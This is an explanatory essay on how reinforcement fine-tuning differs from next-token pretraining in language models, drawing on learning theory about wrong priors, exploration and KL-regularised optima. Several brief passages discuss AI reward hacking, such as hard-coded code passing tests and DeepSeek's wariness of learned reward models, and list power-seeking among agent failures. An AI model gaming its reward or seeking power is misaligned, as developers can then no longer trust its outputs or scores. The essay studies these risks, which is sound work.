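# From next-token prediction to reinforcement learning in language models: what changes in how they learn, and whether it brings the failures of agents

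## Training by prediction and training by reward

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network to predict the next token of existing text, such as web pages, books and computer code. This produces the base model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The second stage uses methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents, which are systems that choose actions and learn from the resulting rewards.

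Learning theory distinguishes a pure predictor, which sees the same data whatever it predicts, from an agent, which sees only the data its own actions produce and so can go wrong in ways a predictor cannot. Whether reinforcement fine-tuning brings those failures into language models is an open question with some practical importance. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a warning from the AI developer Anthropic that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

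### Predicting the next token

The probability a language model gives to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes the usual objective as making that product as large as possible for real text. In practice this means lowering the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token and infinite if it was certain of a wrong one. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.61 for one given probability 0.01.

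A model gets the lowest average log loss by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose that in the training text a certain opening leads to "tea" seven times in ten and to "coffee" the other three. If the model gives "tea" the probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), whose only solution is q = 0.7, where the average loss is 0.61. A more confident model, with q = 0.9, has an average loss of 0.76, because "coffee" is the next word three times in ten and the model gave it a probability of only 0.1. A model that splits the probability evenly has an average loss of 0.69.

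The same thing holds for any number of possible tokens. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert derives the average loss as the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is and which no model can reduce. The other is the KL divergence from the data to the model. For distributions P and Q, this is the sum, over all outcomes, of P times ln(P/Q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. In the tea example, the entropy is 0.61, and the KL divergence adds 0.15 for the model at 0.9. A real network has limited capacity and data, so its probabilities only approach the true ones and its average loss stays above the entropy.

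Developers still track pretraining by this number or its exponential, perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, and proposes perplexity as a yardstick that rival companies could share. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which published perplexity figures for 13 of its base models, measured on a fixed set of its code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyses those figures.

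A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. After "What is the capital of France?", it may well write "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. Most developers therefore add a short stage of instruction fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prepared questions and answers. The loss is the same log loss, counted only on the answer tokens. Although this stage comes after pretraining, it is still training by prediction, because the model learns to predict text it did not generate.

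### One step of reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Language model training fits the textbook picture of reinforcement learning only loosely. Lambert illustrates that picture with a thermostat that starts out switching the heater at random, where each switch changes the temperature it faces next. A language model starts with what it learned in pretraining. It usually gets one reward, for the complete output, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote, so a bad answer to one mathematics problem does not make the next one harder. When the model uses tools over many turns, however, a command it runs early on can change what it sees later.

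Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, is an example of how the training works. In a prompt that Lambert uses, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. Suppose it samples eight complete outputs, or rollouts, from its own probabilities. A program extracts the final number from each one and compares it with 77. If two are right, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO gives each rollout an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation. The advantage is 1.73 for a right rollout and −0.58 for a wrong one.

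The algorithm then changes the network's weights to make the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and those in wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move any probability. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

This procedure compares the model's own attempts with one another, without giving it an example answer to copy. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Many developers therefore select problems before training, keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Rare successes get large advantages. When only one rollout in sixteen is right, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it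 an advantage of 3.87. Some later versions of the algorithm drop that division, which removes the extra weight on very easy and very hard problems.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without instruction fine-tuning. This makes R1-Zero an unusually clean example of the change from prediction to reward. Training took 10,400 steps, and at each step DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. The maximum output length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later.

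### Where the score comes from

Unlike a mathematics problem, a request to explain opportunity cost has no answer that a program can check. For requests like this, developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second network called a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the reward model then scores the rollouts. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, whose reward model was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. The comparisons no longer always come from people. For the reward model that scored helpfulness in R1, DeepSeek had one of its own language models compare each pair four times, and kept 66,000 pairs.

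Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and his colleagues coined in 2024, replaces the reward model with a program. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and for code it runs tests. One of the book's examples asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and checks three values, including that the tenth is 55. A function that computed nothing and just had those three values written into it would pass, so a reward described as objective can still go to incorrect code.

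DeepSeek used both sorts of reward but limited its use of learned reward models. It used none for reasoning tasks, because it considered them "susceptible to reward hacking" in large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

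### On-policy data, the KL penalty, entropy and pass@k

Training data are on-policy when the model being trained produced them. What the model can learn therefore depends on what it already does. If it uses a certain method once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts will include that method, and in the other groups the algorithm cannot reinforce it. In practice, the data often come from a slightly earlier version of the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the weights had been updated 15 times by the time the model trained on the last batch.

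The KL penalty subtracts from the objective an amount proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and a reference copy, usually the model as it was at the start of training. If the reference gives two continuations equal probability and the trained model now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. With DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for that one choice is 0.00037, which is small compared with advantages of 1 or more, although the divergences add up over a long output. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move further from its starting point. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models of 2026, among those trained without the penalty. An argument that relies on the penalty to keep a model near its base therefore does not apply to every current system.

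Entropy, which appeared above as a property of text, can also measure how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Researchers call a rapid fall in entropy during reinforcement fine-tuning "entropy collapse", after which the model produces little that is new.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right one time in ten has a pass@10 of 0.65. Because p is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. Lambert's *Lecture 5* gives the standard formula, by which two correct answers in eight attempts yield an estimated pass@4 of 0.79. When k is large, even a low success rate produces a high score.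 *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate of one in eight already puts pass@256 at practically 1. Pass@1 measures how dependable a model is, while pass@k at large k measures whether it can reach the answer at all, so the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities is largely about pass@k results.

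### Four changes and five failures

Reinforcement fine-tuning differs from pretraining in four ways that affect how the model learns. One is who produces the data. Pretraining text exists before training begins, and the model's errors can't change it. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the prompts still come from outside, but the model writes everything that gets a score.

Training by reward also changes what the score favours, and so what the model's probabilities mean. In the earlier example, the opening leads to "tea" seven times in ten. If the model must now name the drink and gets a reward of 1 for being right, saying "tea" with probability 0.7, as log loss taught it to, gives an average reward of 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always saying "tea" gives 0.7. Reward therefore favours putting all the probability on one answer, even though the facts are as uncertain as before. Enough training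 by reward turns the model's probability for an answer from a forecast about text, as it was after pretraining, into the rate at which the model gives that answer, and the reward doesn't require that rate to match the forecast.

The last change is in how much the model can learn from each example. Pretraining provides the correct next token at every position, while a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information for a whole rollout, which could be tens of thousands of tokens long for R1-Zero.

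Writers on learning theory and AI safety attribute at least five failures to agents:

1. An agent may hold a wrong belief indefinitely, because the belief leads it to avoid the very experience that would correct it.
2. An agent may make a mistake that it cannot undo, so that the lesson comes too late to be of use.
3. An agent may take its own past actions as evidence about the world, as though someone better informed had chosen them.
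4. An agent may game its reward, getting a high score by means that its designers did not intend.
5. An agent may seek power or resources as a means, since these help with almost any goal.

The untested wrong belief is the reason to compare prediction with reinforcement, because the theorems on wrong priors sharply distinguish a learner that only watches from one that acts. Those theorems do not establish the other four failures in language models, and evidence for one of the four is not evidence for the rest. For instance, DeepSeek's trouble with learned reward models is evidence about reward gaming, but not about whether a model trained in the same way would seek power.

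## Why a wrong prior harms an agent more than a predictor

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a set of hypotheses about where its data come from, with a probability, or weight, for each. As data arrive, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that made those data likely and lowers the weight of the rest. The prior can be wrong by giving the truth only a small weight or no weight at all. In the second case the prior is misspecified, and no amount of data will correct it. Either error does limited harm to a learner that only predicts, but may keep harming a learner that acts for as long as it runs.

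### What a wrong prior costs a predictor

A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of its hypotheses according to their weights. The probability ξ(x) that it gives to a text x is therefore a sum with one term for each hypothesis. If the true hypothesis μ has prior weight w, one of those terms is w·μ(x), and since no term is negative, ξ(x) is at least w·μ(x) however long the text is. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

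ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w)

The left-hand side, averaged over texts drawn from the true source, is the KL divergence from the truth to the predictor, summed over all tokens. The total expected error therefore has a ceiling that does not rise with the length of the text. Leike (2016) derives the bound this way in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, and *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives it in the same form. If w is 0.001, the ceiling is 6.9 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). On average, then, at most 69 predictions can be off by 0.1 nats or more, even in an endless text.

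The argument is simpler when the sequence is deterministic. Whenever the symbol the predictor gave the highest probability turns out to be wrong, the right symbol had a probability of at most one half, so ξ falls by at least half. But ξ can't fall below w. If w is 0.001, the predictor can make at most nine such mistakes, because a tenth would take ξ to 1/1024 or less, which is below w.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. If a learner gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, then with probability 1 its forecasts converge to the true ones. This includes forecasts about the infinite future, such as whether every raven that ever turns up will be black. Two people whose priors meet this condition will end up agreeing, even if those priors are very different. The theorem puts no limit on how long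 this takes, but it holds even for a poor prior, as long as the prior meets the condition.

A misspecified prior isn't open-minded in that sense. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin's flips are independent, with a fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the learner's probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles on one half. That is a fair approximation, although the learner's log loss is still 0.69 nats per flip on a fully predictable sequence. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the probability never settles. At the end of each run, the outcome that has just been repeating makes up about two-thirds of all flips so far, so the rule gives it a probability of about two-thirds, but it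 doesn't appear at all in the next run. The rule corrects itself slowly over that run, which is twice as long as the last, and then makes the same error in the other direction.

Even here, the damage is limited. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that, on data from any source, a mixture's expected total loss exceeds that of any one of its hypotheses by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's weight. Laplace's rule spreads its weight over infinitely many biases, so the bound becomes ln(n + 1) for n flips. Over a million flips, the learner can lose at most 13.8 nats more than someone who gives every flip even odds, whatever the coin does. A predictor with only wrong hypotheses still predicts nearly as well as the best of them, because every flip tests all the hypotheses and the learner's forecasts don't affect which flips it sees.

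These results describe an ideal Bayesian mixture, which a trained network only approximates. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose expected loss exceeds the ideal by a small amount η. The extra prediction error is only of order η when averaged over environments according to their prior weights, but it can be of order η/w in a particular environment of weight w. If η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, η/w is 10,000, whereas the ideal mixture's error would be of order 20. To show this, Li and Teng take a sequence with a very rare opening and replace the predictor's forecasts after that opening with coin flips. Average loss hardly changes because the opening is so rare, but when it does occur, the predictor does no better than guessing for a long time. So a passive predictor can be bad at rare things too. The remedy is more data about them, and Li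 and Teng offer their result as an argument for fine-tuning on tasks that are important but scarce in the training text.

### A belief that the agent never tests

An agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses describe environments, meaning what follows each possible action, and a Bayesian agent takes the action with the highest expected future reward under its mixture of these hypotheses. The limiting case is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and more to simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful in theory because a missing hypothesis cannot explain its failures.

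Merging of opinions still works for such an agent, but only for the actions it takes. Leike proves that the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth. The proof does not cover actions the agent never takes, and its estimates for those may stay wrong forever.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can keep an agent following a foolish policy. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected reward per step, with later steps discounted. For any computable policy π, however foolish, any mixture ξ that gives weight to every computable environment, and any ε above zero, there is another such mixture, ξ′, which Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. Under ξ′, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing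 to follow it, calculated under ξ, is above ε.

The proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior mixes ν and ξ in the proportion 1 to ε. While the agent follows π, both environments assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, while following π is worth more than ε, so the agent never deviates. With ε at 0.1, the agent is 91 per cent sure that deviating leads to hell, and it values deviating at about 0.09 at most.

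Changing the programming language that defines which hypotheses count as simple changes a predictor's number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike gives an example in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. If the agent is dogmatic about a policy π that gets only a third of the bits right, it will do worse than tossing a coin. If the same agent cares only about its next reward, it succeeds at the task, because it ignores the later losses that its prior predicts for departing from π.

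Two hypotheses are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a familiar action yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried action would yield 1 per step. The agent gives this true hypothesis a probability of 0.4. It gives 0.6 to a false hypothesis that the untried action permanently reduces the reward to 0, whatever the agent does next. The agent expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 per step from the untried action, so it stays with the familiar one. Both hypotheses predict the same reward for the familiar action, so collecting that reward doesn't change the agent's beliefs. After a million steps, it still gives 0.6 to the false hypothesis and has missed 0.5 of reward on each step.

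Suppose an observer with the same beliefs sees one trial of the untried action. The reward of 1 is impossible under the false hypothesis, so the observer's probability for that hypothesis drops from 0.6 to zero. The observer's log loss for the whole episode is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, and does not rise after that trial. The prior was not misspecified, since it gave the truth a probability of 0.4, far more than the 0.001 in the earlier example. The agent still did worse than any predictor because it never produced the evidence that would have changed its beliefs.

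The false belief lasts here because the agent has "no way back" from a bad trial. If it could return to the familiar action, then with T steps left, trying the other action once and then keeping the better of the two would bring an expected 0.4T + 0.6 × 0.5(T − 1), or 0.7T − 0.3. Staying with the familiar action brings 0.5T, so the trial is better whenever two or more steps remain. The false belief therefore lasts only if mistakes are permanent or the agent is very short-sighted.

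The agent is not reasoning badly, since staying put would be sensible if the 0.6 came from good evidence. Leike describes two environments. In the first, one opening move leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and in the second the moves are swapped. Whatever the agent does first, it gets 0 forever in one of the two. No theory of learning can prevent this, because the agent must make an irreversible choice before it has any evidence.

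Choosing a sensible prior over a dogmatic one makes lasting failure rarer but does not eliminate it. Laurent Orseau proved that, for every prior over the computable environments, a Bayesian agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and expects no net benefit from exploring further. Some environment always improves in a place where the agent has stopped looking, and in that environment the agent permanently falls short of the best attainable value by one half.

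Deliberate exploration gives more protection against a wrong prior. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, then updates the weights and draws again. In the case above, it would try the untried action on its first draw with probability 0.4. Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's performance and the best policy's shrinks to zero whenever the true hypothesis has some prior weight. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, the reward the agent loses per step goes to zero too, under mild conditions on the discount.

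A bad prior still harms this agent more than a predictor. According to *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015), the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows with √(1/p) when the truth has a small prior weight p. Simulations of 10,000 steps, averaged over 2,000 runs, support this. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the regret grows tenfold, while the upper bound on the predictor's extra loss only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2 nats.

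*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) measures the error differently, by the largest difference ε between the probabilities that the wrong prior and the right one give to any event. The loss over H steps is then at most of order H²ε. Roughly, this is because the error can change the agent's choice at each step with a probability of about ε, and one changed choice can affect all later rewards. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) notes that this worst-case bound can be misleading, because in the hardest instances the truth may get less and less weight as the horizon grows.

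### When every hypothesis is wrong

In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined an equilibrium for agents whose hypotheses are all false. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and it favours the hypotheses that come closest, in KL divergence, to the data that action produces. The second condition makes a false belief stable. Another action might produce data that fit the belief very badly, but the agent has no reason to take it.

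Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyzed Thompson sampling with two actions and two wrong models. If the same action is best under both models, the data come from a fixed source and the learner settles on the better-fitting model, as a passive observer would. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which model fits better under each action. One application is a monopolist who learns about demand from sales but misjudges how strongly buyers react to price.

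Suppose, for example, the firm believes that it loses one sale for every dollar it adds to the price p. Its optimistic model predicts 12 − p sales and its pessimistic model 8 − p, so revenue is highest at a price of 6 under the first and 4 under the second. In truth, sales average 7.5 − 0.5p. At a price of 6 the firm sells 4.5 units, which is nearer to the optimistic forecast of 6 than to the pessimistic forecast of 2. At a price of 4 it sells 5.5, which is nearer to the pessimistic forecast of 4 than to the optimistic forecast of 8. Each price thus produces evidence for the model under which it is the best price. The firm ends up charging one of them forever, and which one depends on early luck. If it settles on 4, its sales keep supporting the pessimistic model, even though it takes in 22 a period rather than the 27 it would take in at a price of 6.

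Suppose instead that buyers are more sensitive to price than the firm believes, with true sales of 12.5 − 1.5p. Now a price of 6 sells 3.5 units, which favours the pessimistic model, and a price of 4 sells 6.5, which favours the optimistic one. Each model loses support whenever the firm acts on it, so the firm keeps switching between the two prices indefinitely. Laplace's rule also swung back and forth on the doubling coin, but that coin was changing, whereas demand here stays the same and the swings come from the firm's own decisions. In this case, and in the unlucky half of the previous one, the loss grows in proportion to time. The beliefs converge regardless of luck only if one model fits better at both prices.

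### Small errors over many steps

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) compare how an approximate model affects supervised learning and sequential control. Their agent has d numerical features for each situation, and a linear formula uses them to give the value of every action with a small error. In supervised learning, where examples come from a fixed source, such an approximation is enough to learn from a reasonable number of examples. In a task of H steps, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with H once the error is on the order of √(H/d), which is about 0.005 for 30 steps and a million features. Du and colleagues also prove that this exponential growth can occur without any approximation error, when a linear formula picks the best action perfectly.

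The hard cases are like a tree of yes-or-no choices with a reward at the end of a single path. Thirty choices make more than a billion paths, and the features give almost no hint of which is the right one, so the agent can do little but try them. Knowing in advance how each action changes the situation doesn't help, because the unknown part is the reward. Text generation is much like this, since adding a token changes the text in a perfectly predictable way and only the final score is unknown.

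Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the agent not knowing which situations it needs to be accurate about. Expert demonstrations supply that knowledge, so imitation learning doesn't need exponentially many samples. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, also have good guarantees if training starts from situations that an optimal policy would tend to visit. Pretraining on human text plausibly helps a language model in a similar way, at least on problems that the base model sometimes solves. It doesn't provide this help on problems that the model never comes close to solving.

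### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks misspecification is normal for any agent in the real world. The world is more complex than the agent and contains it, along with people and other machines that may be predicting what it will do, so no hypothesis that fits inside the agent can describe the world exactly. Her alternative, infra-Bayesianism, uses sets of probability distributions as hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other bits completely open. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can have a performance guarantee without an exact description of the world.

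*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay that compares the two theories, calls the guarantees so far "pretty weak" but allows that the approach may lead to something useful. The essay also shows why Kosoy's problem is real, using the example of an agent that keeps finding messages in its observations. Each message promises a large reward later if the agent keeps taking an action that reduces its reward now. Every promise is false, and a new one follows. With the wrong prior, an optimal Bayesian agent can spend a substantial share of its life obeying such messages, even though none of its hypotheses involves a permanent trap.

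According to the essay, neither theory has a good account of what to do about permanent traps. Worst-case reasoning can even make an agent more timid. In the two-action example, if the set includes the possibility that the untried action yields 0 forever, that action's value drops from 0.4 to 0. Infra-Bayesianism may help an agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth, but it gives the agent no extra reason to test a belief it is afraid to test.

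### From the theorems to language model training

The learners in these theorems hold a prior over environments, use it to calculate expected rewards, and choose actions accordingly. Policy-gradient training involves no such calculation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) says that current practice treats the pretrained predictor as a "mere initialization" for the policy and does not use it to forecast what an action will lead to. The algorithm has no equivalent of the 0.6 in the worked case. The closest thing is the probability that the model tries the unfamiliar approach. A model may still write in its reasoning that an approach is hopeless and abandon it, in which case something like a belief does affect which data it gets.

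A Bayesian agent that prefers the familiar action takes it every time, whereas a language model in training samples its outputs, so any output with a probability above zero can occur. If the unfamiliar approach has a probability of 0.4, a group of 16 rollouts will almost certainly include it, and training will reinforce it because it earns a higher reward.

A training run may never sample an approach that has a tiny probability. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so an approach with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would have appeared about five times. At one in a billion, the chance of its appearing at all would have been about half a per cent. A finite run can therefore miss such an approach much as an agent that doesn't explore would, especially since entropy often falls during training.

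Resets weaken the analogy further. The dogmatic prior deters exploration because the agent believes exploring could lead to a permanent loss, but a bad answer to a training question results in only one low score. This matches the reversible version of the worked case, in which trying the unknown action is the better choice. Even if the model deletes a file it needs halfway through a long programming task, the next rollout can start from a fresh copy. The mistake may still be permanent within the rollout where it happens, and long tasks have more room for such mistakes than short ones.

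The weights do not reset between rollouts, so a series of unlucky updates can reduce a useful method to a negligible probability. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at various points in the run, and can go back to one if they notice that training has gone wrong. A sudden drop in reward is easy to see, but the reward curve does not show that the model has stopped trying a better method, just as the monopolist's accounts do not show what the other price would have earned.

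Despite all these differences, two scoring rules that agree on every output the model sampled still produce exactly the same training run, however much they disagree about everything else. This requires no assumption about beliefs. The lower bounds of Du and colleagues also hold, since they apply to any learning method, but they concern worst cases, so we can learn little from them about a model that starts with a fair chance of success. The prediction bounds apply to learning by log loss, so they are relevant to pretraining but not to the reward stage. The dogmatic-prior theorem, Berk–Nash equilibrium and the results on Thompson sampling become analogies, which describe a way training could go wrong but can't be used to work out how often it does.

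The analogy is closest for the reward model in RLHF, which is an explicit estimate of unknown human preferences. If it scores an unusual style of answer at 0.4 when people would give it 1, the policy moves away from that style. If developers then collect comparisons from the policy's own outputs, fewer and fewer of them will include an example that could correct the score. When the reward model overrates a style, the policy produces more of it, so any new human comparisons have a good chance of exposing the error. A KL penalty slows the drift in both cases, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a penalty for departing from an imitative base policy can still permit behaviour that the people it imitates would avoid.

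A deployed model loses most of the protection it had in training. If it has access to email, files and payments, its actions can't all be reset, and restoring an old checkpoint does not bring back a deleted database. Random trials that do little harm in training can do lasting harm in deployment, so a model may well be right to avoid an untested action.

Developers commonly keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. A bad result can then change what the model does later in the same conversation, but correcting the model itself has to wait for the next round of training. If that round relies on records of what the model did in use, it will include the outcomes of actions the model took but not of those it avoided. An untested belief could therefore pass from one version of the model to the next, even though every training run had resets, random sampling and checkpoints.

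## What the reward objective does to a pretrained distribution

Reinforcement fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model's probabilities. If the reward comes with a KL penalty, we can calculate the exact distribution that would maximize the objective. This distribution depends only on the base model's probabilities, the rewards and the size of the penalty. Real training runs can produce a different one, and much of the disagreement about what reward does to a language model is about how and how much the two differ.

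### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete output y, r(y) the reward for that output, and β the coefficient of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the trained model to the base model, KL(π‖π₀). Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

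π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the first equation gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the only optimum.

Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.10 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.60 and 0.30. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.5, the right answer's probability is multiplied by e², or 7.39, to give 0.74. The wrong answers' probabilities still add up to 0.90, so the new total is 1.64. Dividing by that total makes the right answer's new probability 0.45.

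| | Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first wrong answer remains twice as likely as the second throughout, because both have the same reward and so the same multiplier. Two right answers would also keep their ratio. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

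The formula assumes a fixed reference model, but DeepSeek periodically replaced its reference. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the multipliers would compound. Two rounds at β = 0.5 would have the same effect as one at 0.25, raising the probability of the right answer to 0.86. A penalty with a moving reference therefore slows the change but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes.

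### Fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning

The optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as a prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the example, the prior odds on the right answer are 1 to 9. Evidence that favours it by a factor of 7.39 changes the odds to 7.39 to 9, a probability of 0.45. As β shrinks towards zero, the evidence becomes decisive and the result is the base model's distribution conditional on being right, so the trained model writes what the base model would have written when it succeeded. If the base model succeeds with probability c, the KL divergence of this distribution from the base model's is ln(1/c) nats, or 2.3 nats when c is 0.10.

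Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or splits it among several if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because the fault is in the objective. Under this objective, the model is a rule for choosing the best action, whereas developers want a varied source of good text. Adding the penalty fixes this by changing the problem to approximating a posterior distribution.

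Developers can also approximate that posterior without reinforcement learning. The simplest way is to sample from the base model and discard unacceptable outputs. Another method, Generative Distributional Control, trains the model to match its target by minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and gets comparable results. Maximising reward without the penalty degrades the text, but minimising a divergence works well on its own, so Korbak and colleagues credit the divergence for the combination's success. On their view, a developer can make two separate mistakes, specifying the wrong target or approximating the right one badly.

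If this view is correct, the worst problems described in the previous section do not arise. The monopolist's final price depended on early luck, but the base model and the reward fully determine the posterior, so every learner that reaches it ends up with the same distribution.

More recent work has strengthened parts of the case. *RL in Name Only?* points out that training is effectively supervised learning driven by outcomes in the usual set-up, where the state is just the text so far and every token gets an equal share of the final reward. In its experiments with Qwen and Llama models on grade-school mathematics and Countdown, a number puzzle, repeated supervised fine-tuning on the models' own filtered answers, both good and bad, performed about as well as GRPO.

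Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection to prediction exact. If p is the probability that the model solves a problem, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, while training by log loss would maximise ln p. This can be expanded as

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

and reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts gets a thousand times the weight. It is also the average gradient over successful attempts alone, which is what one would expect from a method that conditions on success.

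Training still depends on the model's own samples, because a filter can't keep a solution that the model never writes.

Methods with the same theoretical optimum can still give different results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, under ideal assumptions, training a reward model and then optimising against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the human comparisons. It then tests both methods on summarisation with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, using the same comparisons, loss and number of training steps. A GPT-4o judge preferred the summaries from direct fitting to human-written ones 49.7 per cent of the time. The reward-model method, which trains on fresh samples from the language model, raised this to 56.1 per cent. The paper's preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward model is easier to learn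 and narrows the search for a policy.

### Without a penalty, or with few samples

Many RLVR recipes drop the penalty, which sets β to zero, and the formula for π\* then no longer applies. Every distribution that always gives a right answer is optimal, whether it keeps the base model's variety or always repeats the same solution. The limit of π\* as β approaches zero, which is the base model conditional on success, is only one of these optima. They all earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes.

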